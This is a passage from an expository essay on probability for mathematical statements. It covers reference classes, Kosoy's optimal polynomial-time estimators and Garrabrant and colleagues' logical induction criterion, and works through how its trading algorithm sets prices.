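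The same habit misled Pierre de Fermat. He studied the numbers 2^(2^n) + 1. The first five, 3, 5, 17, 257 and 65,537, are all prime, and Fermat conjectured that the rest were too. The sixth is 4,294,967,297, and in 1732 Leonhard Euler found that 641 divides it. About 4.5% of numbers of that size are prime, so this broad class would have given a much better estimate of the probability that the sixth was prime than the first five numbers did.

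The penalty in the Benford algorithm would prevent Fermat's mistake, because five cases hardly affect the algorithm's estimate. But with programs of 1,000 bits, the 98 composite numbers of the form n³ + 1 would hardly affect the estimate either. Because the algorithm guards against coincidences among all possible programs, it gives little weight to evidence that would persuade most people.

Frequencies can also be used to estimate the probability that a whole conjecture is true. Each Fermat number has about twice as many digits as the one before, so the density of primes among numbers of that size roughly halves at each step. From the sixth Fermat number onwards, these densities add up to about 0.09, which suggests that there are probably no Fermat primes beyond the first five. Yuan cites a recent argument of this kind by Boklan and Conway, and similar reasoning yields an estimate for twin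 primes. However, the sum assumes that Fermat numbers are prime as often as other numbers of their size, which is again a choice of reference class. Hájek (2007) argues in *The reference class problem is your problem too* that other interpretations of probability also face this problem.

### A frequency for a single conjecture

The generalised Benford test constrains only limits, so it does not constrain the probability an algorithm assigns to any particular conjecture. An algorithm that passes the test would still pass if we changed its answer for Goldbach's conjecture from 0.9 to 0.001 and replaced its first million answers with random numbers. The explicit error bound does not prevent this, because the constant c can be large enough to accommodate any finite number of exceptions.

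One possible reply is to turn the conjecture A into an infinite sequence of sentences, as Garrabrant and colleagues do by adding two negations at a time: A, not-not-A, not-not-not-not-A and so on. If ZFC proves A, it proves every sentence in the sequence, so the sequence is an irreducible pattern with probability 1, and the algorithm's probabilities approach 1 along it. If ZFC refutes A, they approach 0. But these limits only show whether ZFC proves or refutes A, and don't explain what a probability of 0.9 means before anyone has found a proof.

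Garrabrant and colleagues did not know whether the algorithm's probabilities converge when A is undecided. They also left open whether any algorithm could pass the generalised test while its probabilities for each sentence and its double negations converged to a coherent assignment. *Benford Test with Gaps* considers patterns that mix undecided sentences with provable and refutable ones. Its author knew of no algorithm that could handle these patterns as desired, and proved that none could satisfy a similar but stronger requirement.

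A better reply is to judge a predictor by its whole record. The probability it gives for a single conjecture then has a meaning because we can test the same method on many other statements. Roth and Tolbert prove that if two methods pass all the same tests but disagree about most statements, further testing will rule out at least one of them, given enough cases.

Suppose two predictors estimate the probability that an odd number near a million is prime. The first checks only whether the number is divisible by 3, and gives 0 if it is and 21.7% if not. The second checks only for divisibility by 5, and gives 0 or 18.1%. Each probability matches the frequency of primes in the class it covers. But over a quarter of the odd numbers are divisible by 3 and not by 5. The first predictor gives these 0 and the second gives them 18.1%. None of them is prime, so we can correct the second predictor. The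 first makes the same mistake with numbers divisible by 5 and not by 3. If we correct both and recalculate the frequency of primes among the numbers divisible by neither, both predictors give those numbers 27%.

The general argument is the same. Suppose two models differ by more than ε on at least a fraction ε of cases. On at least half of those cases, the same model gives the higher probability. The models' average predictions there differ by more than ε, so at least one of the averages must be off by more than ε/2. Correcting that model reduces its average squared error by about ε³, up to a constant factor. The error cannot fall below zero, so the corrections must end after on the order of 1/ε³ rounds. By then the models rarely disagree by more than ε. As a rough guide, Roth and Tolbert calculate that 800 rounds and 34,000 cases would bring two fairly accurate models to within 0.05 of each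 other on 95% of cases.

They acknowledge that this does not solve the problem for individual statements. Two predictors that agree on 95% of statements may still disagree about Goldbach's conjecture. Their theorem also assumes that someone can draw cases at random from a fixed distribution. A hospital that predicts which patients will return has a supply of such cases, but for mathematical statements someone must first choose the distribution, and a predictor's average error depends on that choice.

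## Least average error within a bound on computation

Complexity theory studies how much time and memory problems require. One branch includes the missing distribution in its definition of a problem, which consists of a class of questions and the probability of meeting each one. *Optimal Polynomial-Time Estimators* (Kosoy, 2016) defines a good predictor for such a problem as a polynomial-time program whose average error no other polynomial-time program can noticeably improve on. MIRI's *New paper* (2016) presents the idea as a new framework for reasoning under logical uncertainty.

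### Knowledge as an ability to answer

Aaronson (2011) argues in *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* that an account of what a person with limited time knows needs this kind of theory. He borrows an example from the philosopher Robert Stalnaker. Someone asked whether 43 × 37 = 1591 can probably work it out, for instance as (40 + 3)(40 − 3) = 1600 − 9. If asked for the prime factors of 1591, the same person will probably struggle, although the answer is the same fact. A list of the sentences they know would have to include this fact or leave it out, and neither seems right.

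Aaronson suggests that much of what we call knowledge is an ability. Someone who knows Spanish, or the rules of bridge, has an algorithm that can answer a large range of questions in a reasonable time. Aaronson argues that this view does not bring omniscience back in another form, even though such abilities can be combined. Someone who can efficiently compute two functions can also efficiently compute their sum, but rules of this kind do not imply that they can compute everything. A polynomial-time program that calls another such program as a subroutine still runs in polynomial time, and many computable functions cannot be computed in polynomial time.

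The same theory covers the search for proofs. In a 1956 letter to John von Neumann, Gödel asked how quickly a machine could decide whether a sentence has a proof of at most n symbols. Whether this can be done in polynomial time is a form of the open question of whether P = NP, that is, whether every problem whose solutions are easy to check is also easy to solve. If a polynomial-time method exists and is fast enough in practice, a predictor does not need probabilities for questions about proofs of limited length. Almost all complexity theorists assume that no polynomial-time method exists.

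### The definition

Kosoy's definition uses the following symbols:

- f is the function to predict. For a yes-or-no question x, f(x) is 1 if the answer is yes and 0 if it is no.
- k is a whole number that indexes the size of the questions, and Dᵏ is a probability distribution over the questions of size k.
- P is a program that takes k and x and returns a fraction, in time polynomial in k. Q is any other program of this kind. Both may use random numbers.
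- E is the average over questions drawn from Dᵏ, and over any random numbers the program uses.
- ε is a *negligible* function of k, which means that it shrinks faster than 1/k, 1/k², 1/k³ and every other fixed power.

P is an *optimal polynomial-time estimator* for f and D if, for every Q, there is a negligible ε such that for all k

E[(P(k, x) − f(x))²] ≤ E[(Q(k, x) − f(x))²] + ε(k).

The definition needs the margin ε because a program can store the correct answers to any finite number of questions, so for any particular k, some Q could beat P.

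Kosoy introduces the idea with a bet on a licence plate. A friend offers ten-to-one odds that 7,614,829 is composite. You check that 2, 3 and 5 do not divide it, estimate a 22% chance that it is prime, and take the bet. You lose, because the number is 271 × 28,099. Kosoy acknowledges in a footnote that this example does not fit the definition. A polynomial-time program can test whether a number is prime, so an optimal estimator must answer almost every such question correctly. Obtaining 22% would require a tighter limit on computation, and she suggests NC, the class of problems that many processors working in parallel can solve very quickly.

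### Why the error is squared

Suppose a predictor can't distinguish between the questions in some group, and the answer is yes for a share p of them. If it returns q for all of them, its average squared error is

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = p(1 − p) + (q − p)².

The average squared error is smallest when q = p. For a group in which 27% of the answers are yes, returning 0.27 gives an error of about 0.197, while 0.5 gives 0.25 and 0 gives 0.27. With the absolute error |q − f(x)| instead, the best answer would be 0, so minimizing the error would not lead the predictor to report its uncertainty.

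The same holds for quantities other than yes-or-no answers. If the predictor is given only some summary m(x) of the question, the answer with the least squared error on average is the mean of f over all questions with that summary, called the *conditional expectation* of f given m(x). Kosoy replaces the limit on information with a limit on time. Her estimator is given the whole question, which determines the answer, but can use only what it can compute from the question in polynomial time.

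### No efficient test finds a pattern in the errors

An optimal estimator's errors have no pattern that an efficient program could detect. Let S be any polynomial-time program that sees the question and P's answer and returns a number between −1 and 1. We can think of S as an opponent trying to predict whether P's answer is too high or too low. Kosoy calls the following property orthogonality:

E[(P(k, x) − f(x)) × S(k, x, P(k, x))] is negligible.

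To see why, suppose that for some S this average is a positive number c. Subtracting c × S from P's answers changes the average squared error by −2c² + c² × E[S²]. Since S² is at most 1, the error falls by at least c², so P would not be optimal. If c were 0.1, for example, the error would fall by at least 0.01.

The corrected program needs at least a rough value of c, which may vary with k. Kosoy therefore proves the result for programs with *advice*, a short string stored in advance for each k. The advice need not be computable. The converse, that every estimator with the orthogonality property is optimal, holds without advice. Logical induction also tests a predictor against polynomial-time opponents, but those opponents are traders who bet against it.

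Several rules of probability follow from orthogonality. For example, if two sets have no questions in common, the sum of their estimators is an estimator for their union. This holds because the error of the sum is the sum of the errors, and no S can find a pattern in either error.

Let M be a set of questions. We can estimate the probability that x is in L, given that it is in M, in two ways. One is to divide an estimate for "x is in both L and M" by an estimate for "x is in M". The other is to find an optimal estimator on questions drawn only from M. Kosoy proves that the ratio, kept within the range of possible answers, is also an optimal estimator on those questions. The margin of error grows as M becomes rarer, and is a hundred times larger if M contains only one question in a hundred.

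The product rule requires a notion of independence. Suppose we draw two questions separately from two distributions and ask whether both answers are yes. Multiplying the two estimates is optimal if a program can efficiently generate questions of the first kind and can also efficiently generate questions of the second kind together with their answers. Under the second condition, the second question and its answer can't help a program answer the first, since the program could generate equally useful examples itself.

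Optimal estimators are also *calibrated*, given enough advice. Among the questions for which P returns a number between 0.7 and 0.8, the fraction whose answer is yes lies between 0.7 and 0.8 to within √(ε/α), where α is the fraction of all questions for which P returns a number in that range. With ε = 0.0001, this bound on the error is 0.02 if the range covers a quarter of the questions and 0.1 if it covers a hundredth.

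All these rules hold on average and up to a small error. They do not make P coherent on every sentence, so the proof that no algorithm computes a coherent assignment does not rule out such estimators.

### A bit that is hard to compute

For most problems, proving that an estimator is optimal is hard because it means showing that no efficient program can do better. Kosoy gives an example based on cryptography. A *one-way function* g is easy to compute but hard to reverse. Given g(x) for a random x, any polynomial-time program has only a negligible chance of finding an input that produces g(x). Multiplication is a familiar candidate. Aaronson notes that much of the encryption on the internet relies on the belief that factoring a number is far harder than multiplying its factors.

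Assume that g is one-way and never gives the same output for two inputs. The problem is then as follows:

1. Draw two random strings x and y of k bits each.
2. Show the predictor g(x) and y, but not x.
3. Ask whether the number of positions where x and y both have a 1 is odd.

For example, if x is 1011 and y is 1101, both have a 1 in two positions, the first and the last, so the answer is no. Anyone who knows x and y can find the answer at once. But a theorem by Oded Goldreich and Leonid Levin implies that no polynomial-time program given only g(x) and y can guess the answer with probability noticeably above 1/2.

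It follows that a program that always returns 1/2 is optimal. Its error is 1/4 on every question, because (1/2 − 0)² and (1/2 − 1)² both equal 1/4. Suppose another program Q had an average error of 1/4 − δ. We could then build a guesser that runs Q and outputs "yes" with the probability that Q returns. Its chance of being wrong is the average distance between Q's answer and the truth, which is at most √(1/4 − δ) and so at most 1/2 − δ. With δ = 0.01, the guesser would be right at least 51% of the time for arbitrarily large k, contradicting the theorem.

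Here the definition gives the intuitive answer, 1/2, for a bit that is fixed but too hard to compute within the bound. The result assumes that one-way functions exist, which nobody has proved and which would imply that P ≠ NP. The answer also depends on how we ask the question, as in Stalnaker's example. If we show the predictor x instead of g(x), the correct bits stay the same, but a simple program computes them all, so the constant 1/2 is no longer optimal.

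### When an optimal estimator exists

Kosoy proves two general existence theorems. Both treat the time limit t as separate from the size of the question and allow a margin of error larger than a negligible one. For questions of a fixed size, for example, they allow an excess error of 1/log₂ t, which is still 0.01 when t is 2^100. Halving this error requires squaring the time limit.

The first theorem applies to every problem, even one whose answers no program can compute, if the estimator may store advice whose length grows like the logarithm of t. For questions of each size, the advice is the short program with the least average squared error when run for t steps. The forum post *predictor schemes with logarithmic advice* uses the same construction. The estimator is fast once it has the advice, but finding the advice may take enormously long or be impossible.

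The second theorem removes the need for such advice if a program can efficiently generate questions from the distribution together with their answers, or with estimates of the answers that are right on average. Kosoy compares this to an exam in which the examiner knows the answers but the candidates can't easily find them. The hard-bit problem has this property, because whoever draws x and y can compute both the question and the answer. The estimator then works in four steps:

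1. Generate a batch of solved examples.
2. List every program of at most about log₂ t bits.
3. Run each program for t steps on every example and calculate its average squared error.
4. Run the program with the smallest error on the actual question.

With t = 1,000,000, the list contains about a million programs of up to 19 bits each. Almost no useful programs are that short, so the theorem shows that an optimal estimator exists but does not provide a practical one.

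Solved examples are also hard to obtain for the sentences that interest mathematicians. A program could generate random valid proofs and print either the last line or its negation, which gives sentences with known answers. But an estimator trained on these would be optimal for sentences from random proofs, which may have little in common with the conjectures mathematicians pose.

Without advice, some problems have no optimal estimator. Suppose the only question for each k is whether the k-th program in some list of all programs halts. An optimal estimator P must do at least as well, up to a negligible margin, as the program that always returns 0 and the program that always returns 1. For every k, one of these two is exactly right, so P's error must be negligible. Rounding P's answers would then solve the halting problem for all but finitely many programs, which is impossible.

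The same reasoning applies to the Benford test, which also has one sentence for each n. A predictor that always returns 0.301 passes that test but is not optimal in Kosoy's sense. Whenever the first digit of 3 ↑ⁿ 3 is a 1, its error is about 0.49, while the program that always returns 1 makes no error. If no polynomial-time program can find these digits, no optimal estimator without advice exists for the sequence. With one bit of advice for each n, an optimal estimator would exist, but only because the advice would contain the answers. The problem is that the definition compares programs separately at every size. If each Dᵏ instead drew a sentence at random from the first k, the average error would be about 0.21 for always returning 0.301, 0.30 for always returning 0, and 0.70 for always returning 1.

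Kosoy leaves open the important case of questions of the form "does this program accept some string of k bits?", which include whether a sentence has a proof of a given length. Under the looser margin, an optimal estimator with logarithmic advice exists for a suitable distribution over these questions, but there is probably no optimal estimator without advice. It is not known whether a fixed number of bits of advice would be enough.

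### How far the definition fixes the answers

Two estimators P and Q with the orthogonality property must nearly agree if the length of the questions is bounded by a polynomial in k. An efficient program can compute the difference P − Q, so it can serve as the test S for both estimators. The averages of (P − f)(P − Q) and (Q − f)(P − Q) are therefore both negligible. Subtracting the second from the first gives the average of (P − Q)², so that is negligible too.

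Kosoy extends this to conditional estimates whose condition is false. Estimating what would be true if a false mathematical statement held can be meaningful, even though in ordinary logic everything follows from a contradiction. Suppose an optimal estimator for "x is in M" never gives a very low probability, even when x is not in M. Then any two optimal estimators for questions in M also nearly agree, on average, on questions outside it, and this guarantee is stronger when M is less predictable.

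Optimal estimators agree on average but can differ on individual inputs. In the hard-bit problem, each string x comes up with probability 1/2^k. A program could return 1 when it sees g(000…0) and 1/2 otherwise. The correct answer for g(000…0) is always 0, because a string of zeros has no 1 in common with any y, so the program's squared error on that input is 1 instead of the 1/4 it would get by returning 1/2. This raises its average error by only 3/4 × 1/2^k, which is negligible, so the program is still optimal. An optimal estimator can therefore assign probability 1 to something false, as long as it does so rarely enough. Kosoy notes that a logarithmic error, which penalises false certainty without limit, might prevent this but creates other difficulties.

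The choice of the distribution D also matters. If x were always the string of zeros, the best program would return 0 for a question that the constant estimator answers with 1/2. The reference class problem thus reappears as the choice of D. But Kosoy proves that, given enough advice, an optimal estimator remains optimal when a polynomial-time program reweights the questions. The margin of error grows in proportion to the increase in weight, so concentrating on a tenth of the questions makes it ten times larger. Concentrating on a single x among 2^k makes it 2^k times larger, and the guarantee no longer constrains the estimator.

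Kosoy doubts that every mathematical sentence has a meaningful probability. A bet on whether 7,614,829 is prime can be settled by a calculation of predictable length, but a bet on whether an odd number can equal the sum of its smaller divisors may never be settled. No proof from the standard axioms of set theory can settle the continuum hypothesis, which concerns the sizes of infinite sets. Her framework therefore starts from a class of questions with given answers instead of a formal language.

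A comment in the forum discussion *questions of reasoning under logical uncertainty* suggests a way to apply such estimators to a single sentence A of a theory. For each k, the method divides the estimated probability that A has a proof of at most k characters by the sum of that estimate and the corresponding one for not-A. As k grows, the ratio tends to 1 if a consistent theory proves A and to 0 if it refutes A. But if the theory leaves A undecided, both estimates should be 0, and the ratio depends on the estimator's errors.

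## The logical induction criterion and its algorithm

Kosoy's definition evaluates a predictor by its average error, so it needs a probability distribution over questions. The logical induction criterion, which Garrabrant and colleagues proposed in *Logical Induction*, doesn't need one. It tests a sequence of probability assignments to all sentences against efficient bettors.

Garrabrant had already worked on two parts of the problem with other co-authors. The algorithm that passes the generalised Benford test learns frequencies, and the algorithm in *Inductive Coherence* respects provable relations between sentences, often long before anyone could find the proofs. Nobody had shown that either algorithm could do both, and Garrabrant and colleagues wrote in *Inductive Coherence* that it was not yet clear how to reconcile the two approaches.

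### Respecting relations before proving them

Suppose a program f, given a number n, outputs 0, outputs 1 or runs forever. The sentences "f(n) = 0" and "f(n) = 1" cannot both be true, so a good predictor should give them probabilities that sum to at most 1, even if running f on n would take centuries. Coherence in the limit does not require this, because it does not constrain the probabilities at any finite stage.

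Inductive coherence is a stronger requirement. Call a sequence of sentences A₁, A₂, … *quickly computable* if a program can write the sentences out in order and reach Aₙ in time polynomial in n. The sentences "f(n) = 0" form such a sequence however slow f is, because writing the sentence down does not involve running f. An approximation scheme Prₙ is *inductively coherent* over PA if it meets three conditions:

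1. The probability Prₙ gives to a contradiction tends to 0.
2. If the sequence Aₙ is quickly computable and PA proves that each sentence in it implies the next, then Prₙ(Aₙ) converges.
3. If the sequences Aₙ, Bₙ and Cₙ are quickly computable and PA proves, for every n, that exactly one of the three sentences is true, then Prₙ(Aₙ) + Prₙ(Bₙ) + Prₙ(Cₙ) tends to 1.

For the program f, we can take Aₙ to be "f(n) = 0", Bₙ to be "f(n) = 1" and Cₙ to be "f(n) is neither". If instead every Aₙ is a theorem and Bₙ and Cₙ are contradictions, then Prₙ(Aₙ) tends to 1, however fast the proofs grow in length. If PA proves that Aₙ and Bₙ are equivalent, we can apply the third condition to Aₙ, not-Aₙ and a contradiction, and then to Bₙ, not-Aₙ and a contradiction. Subtracting the two results shows that Prₙ(Aₙ) − Prₙ(Bₙ) tends to 0. The conditions also imply coherence in the limit, because a sequence that repeats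 a single sentence is quickly computable.

The algorithm that satisfies these conditions is based on the version of Demski's process that draws random programs. In round n it starts with the first n axioms, draws about 2^n programs and runs each for 2^n steps. It accepts the sentences that a program prints unless a search of limited length finds a conflict with what it has already accepted. Prₙ(A) is the probability that A is among the accepted sentences.

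Suppose a program prints an endless list of theorems. After enough rounds, the process has almost certainly drawn this program, and the process's searches are long enough to expose any earlier program that contradicts it. From then on, the process accepts every theorem the program has printed so far, including those whose proofs are much too long to find. It can do this because it accepts or rejects all of a program's claims together.

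This does not ensure that the process's probabilities match the digits' frequencies. For large n, the probabilities that the n-th digit of pi is 0 through 9 must sum to nearly 1, but they would also do so if one digit had probability 0.91 and each of the others had 0.01.

*Logical Induction* covers both kinds of mistake by treating probabilities as prices for tickets that pay a dollar if a claim is true. If the probabilities of the ten digits summed to 0.8, a bettor could buy a ticket on every digit for 80 cents in total and be sure of collecting a dollar. If tickets on the digit 7 always cost one cent, a bettor could profit by buying them repeatedly, since about one in ten would pay off.

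### Prices and possible worlds

A *pricing* is a computable function that gives every sentence a fraction between 0 and 1. If the price of S is 0.27, anyone can buy or sell shares in S for 27 cents each. A share is worth $1 if S is true and nothing otherwise. A *market* is a computable sequence of pricings, one for each day.

Garrabrant and colleagues compare a market to a spreadsheet with a row for every sentence and a column for every day. A reasoner fills it in one column at a time. Writing the numbers down separates what she believes now from what she could work out. For example, most people know at once that 1 + 1 + 1 + 1 is even, but have to count the ones in a longer sum to tell. In the market that Garrabrant and colleagues construct, only finitely many sentences have a price other than 0 on any given day.

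The deductive process publishes theorems while the market runs, so shares must be valued while some of their sentences are neither proved nor disproved. Garrabrant and colleagues value the shares in every *world* (an assignment of true or false to all sentences) that the published theorems have not ruled out.

A world is possible on day n if it obeys the rules for "and", "or" and "not" and makes true every theorem the deductive process has published by day n. It need not obey any other rule of logic. For example, "every number is even" counts as a single unit, so a world can make it true and "7 is even" false until the process publishes theorems that connect them. The deductive process gives an exact meaning to Hacking's idea of personally possible worlds.

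Suppose someone buys four shares in "1+1=2" at 90 cents, sells three shares in "1+1≠2" at 5 cents and sells one share in Goldbach's conjecture at 98 cents. This costs $3.60 − $0.15 − $0.98 = $2.47. There are four kinds of world to consider:

| World | Value of the shares | Net worth |
|---|---|---|
| "1+1=2" and Goldbach's conjecture are true | $3 | $0.53 |
| Only "1+1=2" is true | $4 | $1.53 |
| Only Goldbach's conjecture is true | −$4 | −$6.47 |
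| Neither is true | −$3 | −$5.47 |

Selling a share creates a debt of $1 if the sentence is true, so some of the values are negative. Once the process publishes "1+1=2", only the first two rows remain possible, and the trade is certain to make a profit even though Goldbach's conjecture is still open.

### Traders

A *trading strategy* for day n specifies how many shares to buy in each of finitely many sentences, as a function of the prices up to and including that day. A negative number means selling. The function may combine prices and rational numbers only by adding, multiplying, taking the larger of two numbers, and dividing by a number that is at least 1.

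One such strategy compares the price of S with the price of not-not-S. It buys the cheaper sentence and sells the more expensive one, each in an amount equal to the price difference. If S costs $0.40 and not-not-S costs $0.45, it buys 0.05 shares in S and sells 0.05 shares in not-not-S. The payoffs of the two holdings cancel in every possible world, so the strategy gains 0.05 × $0.05 = $0.0025.

All these functions are continuous, so a small change in the prices makes only a small change in the trade. This excludes the rule "buy a share if the price is below 0.50, and otherwise sell one". The algorithm will need prices at which trading brings almost no profit in any world, and no such prices exist for this rule. A trader following it gains 51 cents at a price of 0.49 if the sentence is true, and 50 cents at a price of 0.50 if the sentence is false.

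A continuous version of the rule could buy one share when the price is 0.49 or lower, sell one when it is 0.51 or higher, and shift gradually from buying to selling in between, doing nothing at 0.50. Garrabrant and colleagues interpret continuity as a limit on how precisely a trader can read the prices.

A *trader* is a sequence of trading strategies, one for each day. It is *efficiently computable* if a program can write out the strategy for day n in time polynomial in n. The time allowed grows as the days pass, but no faster than a fixed power of n.

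### When a trader exploits the market

On each day, a trader's cash and shares have a net worth in every world that is still possible. The trader *exploits* the market if the set of these net worths across all days is bounded below but not above.

Suppose the market prices "1+1=2" at 0.50 every day, and a trader buys one share a day. If the process publishes the sentence on day 20, the trader's lowest possible net worth is −$9.50, on day 19, when it has spent $9.50 on shares that are worthless in some possible world. From day 20 onwards, every share is worth $1 in every possible world, so the trader's net worth is 50 cents times the number of days. The trader exploits the market because its possible losses are bounded and its net worth grows without limit.

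This way of valuing shares also makes bets on undecided sentences meaningful. No proof will settle a bet on Gödel's sentence G, but a published theorem can still constrain the combined value of several bets. Suppose PA proves "A or B" but leaves both A and B undecided. A trader buys ten shares in A at 20 cents and ten in B at 30 cents, for $5 in all. Once the process publishes "A or B", the shares are worth at least $10 in every possible world, so the trader has gained at least $5. A trader that can repeat this purchase forever exploits the market.

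The gain needs to be unlimited in only some of the possible worlds. If the price of G were 0 every day, a trader could collect a free share of G each day. Its net worth would never fall below 0, and in the worlds where G is true it would grow by $1 a day. The trader would therefore exploit the market, even though the gain could never be confirmed by a proof in PA.

### The criterion

A market satisfies the *logical induction criterion* relative to a deductive process if no efficiently computable trader exploits it. Such a market is a *logical inductor* over that process. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that every deductive process has a computable logical inductor.

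The criterion weakens the demand that no Dutch book be possible:

| | No Dutch book | Logical induction criterion |
|---|---|---|
| Possible opponents | Anyone, including someone who knows a theorem that the reasoner does not | Traders that a program can run in polynomial time |
| Forbidden result | Any guaranteed loss | Unlimited gains for a trader with limited risk |
| Worlds that count | Those that logic allows | Those that the published theorems have not ruled out |

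A single 26-cent ticket on "1,000,001 is prime" counted as a Dutch book under the classical rule, but it is harmless under the new criterion because an opponent who sells it gains only 26 cents.

Repeating such a mistake can make the market exploitable. Suppose the market kept pricing "n³ + 1 is prime" at 0.27 for each new n, although n³ + 1 is composite for every n above 1. A trader could sell one share, wait until the deductive process refuted the sentence, and then sell a share in the next one. It would risk at most 73 cents at a time and gain 27 cents with every sale, so it would exploit the market. A logical inductor can therefore make any single mistake, but it cannot keep making mistakes that an efficient trader can recognise and profit from.

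In *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience*, Garrabrant and colleagues note that polynomial time is not crucial to the definition. Restricting the traders to linear time, for example, would give a weaker criterion that a faster algorithm might satisfy. The deductive process could also publish theorems of ZFC instead of PA. It could even report non-mathematical facts, such as the bits of a webcam image, and the traders would then bet on what the camera will show.

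### Two shares worth a dollar

Suppose that a share in S costs $0.30 and a share in not-S costs $0.50. Buying one of each costs $0.80. Exactly one of the two sentences is true in every possible world, so the pair is worth $1.

For any prices p and q of S and not-S, a trader can buy 1 − p − q shares in each. The shares cost (1 − p − q)(p + q) and are worth 1 − p − q in every possible world, so the gain is

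(1 − p − q) − (1 − p − q)(p + q) = (1 − p − q)².

| Price of S | Price of not-S | Shares bought in each | Cost | Value | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.20 | 0.04 |
| 0.45 | 0.50 | 0.05 | 0.0475 | 0.05 | 0.0025 |
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.70 | 0.50 | −0.20 | −0.24 | −0.20 | 0.04 |

In the last row the prices sum to more than 1, so the trader sells. It receives 24 cents and owes 20.

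This trader never loses money in a possible world, and its strategy is continuous and easy to compute. If the prices of S and not-S stayed at 0.30 and 0.50, it would gain $1 every 25 days without limit. Its gains stay bounded only if p + q approaches 1. The argument works for undecided sentences too, because it doesn't depend on anyone finding out whether S is true.

The sum must also approach 1 fairly quickly. If it differed from 1 by 1/n on day n, this trader would gain $1/n² that day, for a total of only about $1.64 over all days. But a second trader could buy n times as many shares on day n, still without risk. It would gain $1/n that day, and its total gains would grow without limit.

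Neither trader can correct the individual prices. If a market priced S at 0.01 and not-S at 0.99, neither would trade, whatever S was. If S belonged to a class of sentences that are usually true, those prices would be a mistake, and other traders would have to exploit it.

### Capping and combining the traders

The algorithm has to defeat infinitely many traders, so it combines them into one and sets the prices against the combination.

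The algorithm first needs a list of the efficiently computable traders. No program can pick out exactly the programs that run in polynomial time, so the algorithm lists every pair of a program and a polynomial, and each pair defines a trader. On day n, it runs the program for as many steps as the polynomial allows. If the program produces a valid trading strategy in that time, the algorithm uses it, and otherwise the trader makes no trade that day. Every efficiently computable trader appears somewhere on this list.

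Many traders on the list can lose unlimited amounts, for example by doubling their stake after every loss. Such a trader doesn't exploit the market, but another trader could win unlimited amounts from it while the two together gained nothing. The algorithm therefore passes each trader through a subroutine called *Budgeter*, which limits the trader's losses to b dollars.

If the trader's net worth has already fallen to −b in some possible world, Budgeter stops it from trading. Otherwise Budgeter multiplies the whole of the day's trade by the smallest value, over all possible worlds, of

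1 / max(1, L/(b + V)),

where V is the trader's net worth in that world before the trade and L is what the trade would lose there. Suppose the budget is $5, and in some world the trader has already lost $3 and would lose another $4 today. It has only $2 left there, so Budgeter halves the trade. A trader that never comes close to losing its budget trades exactly as it would without Budgeter.

A subroutine called *TradingFirm* then adds the traders' trades together. It includes a copy of each trader for every whole-dollar budget, and multiplies the trades of the k-th trader's copy with budget b by 2^(−k−b). The first trader's $1 copy has weight 1/4, and the third trader's $2 copy has weight 1/32. The k-th trader joins on day k, so only the first n traders are active on day n.

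Each trader still has infinitely many copies, one for each budget. But the algorithm can calculate an upper limit on what the trader could have lost by day n. All copies with budgets above that limit trade identically, so the algorithm can add up their weights in one step.

The weights also limit the firm's total losses. The copies of the first trader can lose at most 1/4 × $1 + 1/8 × $2 + 1/16 × $3 + …, which adds up to $1. The copies of the second trader can lose at most half as much, those of the third a quarter as much, and so on. The firm therefore can't lose more than $2 in any possible world.

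### Finding prices that leave no profit

The third subroutine, *MarketMaker*, sets today's prices. All earlier prices are already fixed, so the firm's strategy is a continuous function of today's prices alone. MarketMaker must find prices at which the firm gains almost nothing in any world.

Consider the following way to adjust prices. Add to the price of each sentence the number of shares the firm would buy at the current prices, or subtract the number it would sell. If the result is above 1, replace it by 1, and if it is below 0, replace it by 0. At prices that this adjustment leaves unchanged, there are only three possibilities for each sentence:

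- The firm does not trade in it.
- The firm buys it at a price of exactly $1, and so cannot gain, because a share is never worth more.
- The firm sells it at a price of exactly $0, and so cannot gain, because it receives nothing.

Such prices always exist by Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, which states that a continuous function from a cube of any number of dimensions to itself leaves at least one point unmoved. When there is only one sentence to price, we can see this by plotting the adjusted price against the original one. The curve runs from the left side of a square to the right side without a break, so it must meet the diagonal, where the two prices are equal.

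The theorem does not show how to find the prices, and repeating the adjustment may never reach them. Suppose the firm consisted only of the trader that buys 1 − p − q shares in S and in not-S. From prices of 0.30 and 0.50, it would buy 0.20 shares in each, so the adjusted prices would be 0.50 and 0.70. At those prices it would sell 0.20 shares in each, and the next adjustment would return them to 0.30 and 0.50.

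MarketMaker instead searches by brute force. It tries finite lists of sentences and fractional prices until it finds one at which the firm gains at most 1/2^n dollars on day n in every world. It has to allow this small gain because the exact solution may include prices that are not fractions. Since the strategy is continuous, fractions close enough to the exact prices keep the gain within this limit. To check a list, MarketMaker calculates the gain for every combination of truth and falsehood among the sentences the firm trades, or 1,024 combinations for ten sentences.

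An example with two traders shows how the prices can improve as sentences are settled. Suppose each day brings a new sentence of the same kind, which the deductive process settles the next day. At a price of p, one trader buys 0.7 − p shares and the other buys 2 × (0.4 − p). Both have a budget of $1 and, for simplicity, the same weight. Together they buy 1.5 − 3p shares, which is 0 when p = 0.5, so MarketMaker can set that price. The first trader then buys 0.2 shares, and the second sells 0.2.

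If the sentence is true, the first trader gains 10 cents and the second loses 10 cents. After ten true sentences in a row, the second trader has lost its budget and Budgeter stops it. Only the first trader is left, and it does not trade at a price of 0.7. The market price has moved towards the trader that was right, although the two traders together never made a profit.

### Why no efficient trader exploits the result

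The complete algorithm repeats the same two steps every day. TradingFirm computes the combined strategy from the earlier prices, and MarketMaker finds prices for it. Garrabrant and colleagues prove as follows that the result is a logical inductor:

1. In any world, the firm gains at most 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + … dollars over all days, so its net worth never exceeds $1.
2. Suppose that some efficiently computable trader exploits the market. It is the k-th trader on the list for some k. Joining on day k instead of day 1 changes its net worth by at most a fixed amount, so it still exploits the market.
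3. Because the trader exploits the market, its possible losses have a limit. Choose a whole number b above that limit. The copy with budget b then trades exactly like the trader itself, so it also exploits the market.
4. The firm holds this copy with weight 2^(−k−b), and the other copies together can lose at most $2. In every possible world, the firm's net worth is therefore at least 2^(−k−b) times the copy's net worth, minus $2.
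5. The copy's net worth has no upper limit, so the firm's has none either. This contradicts the first step, so no such trader exists.

The budgets are essential in the fourth step, because without them the other traders could lose as much as the successful one gained.

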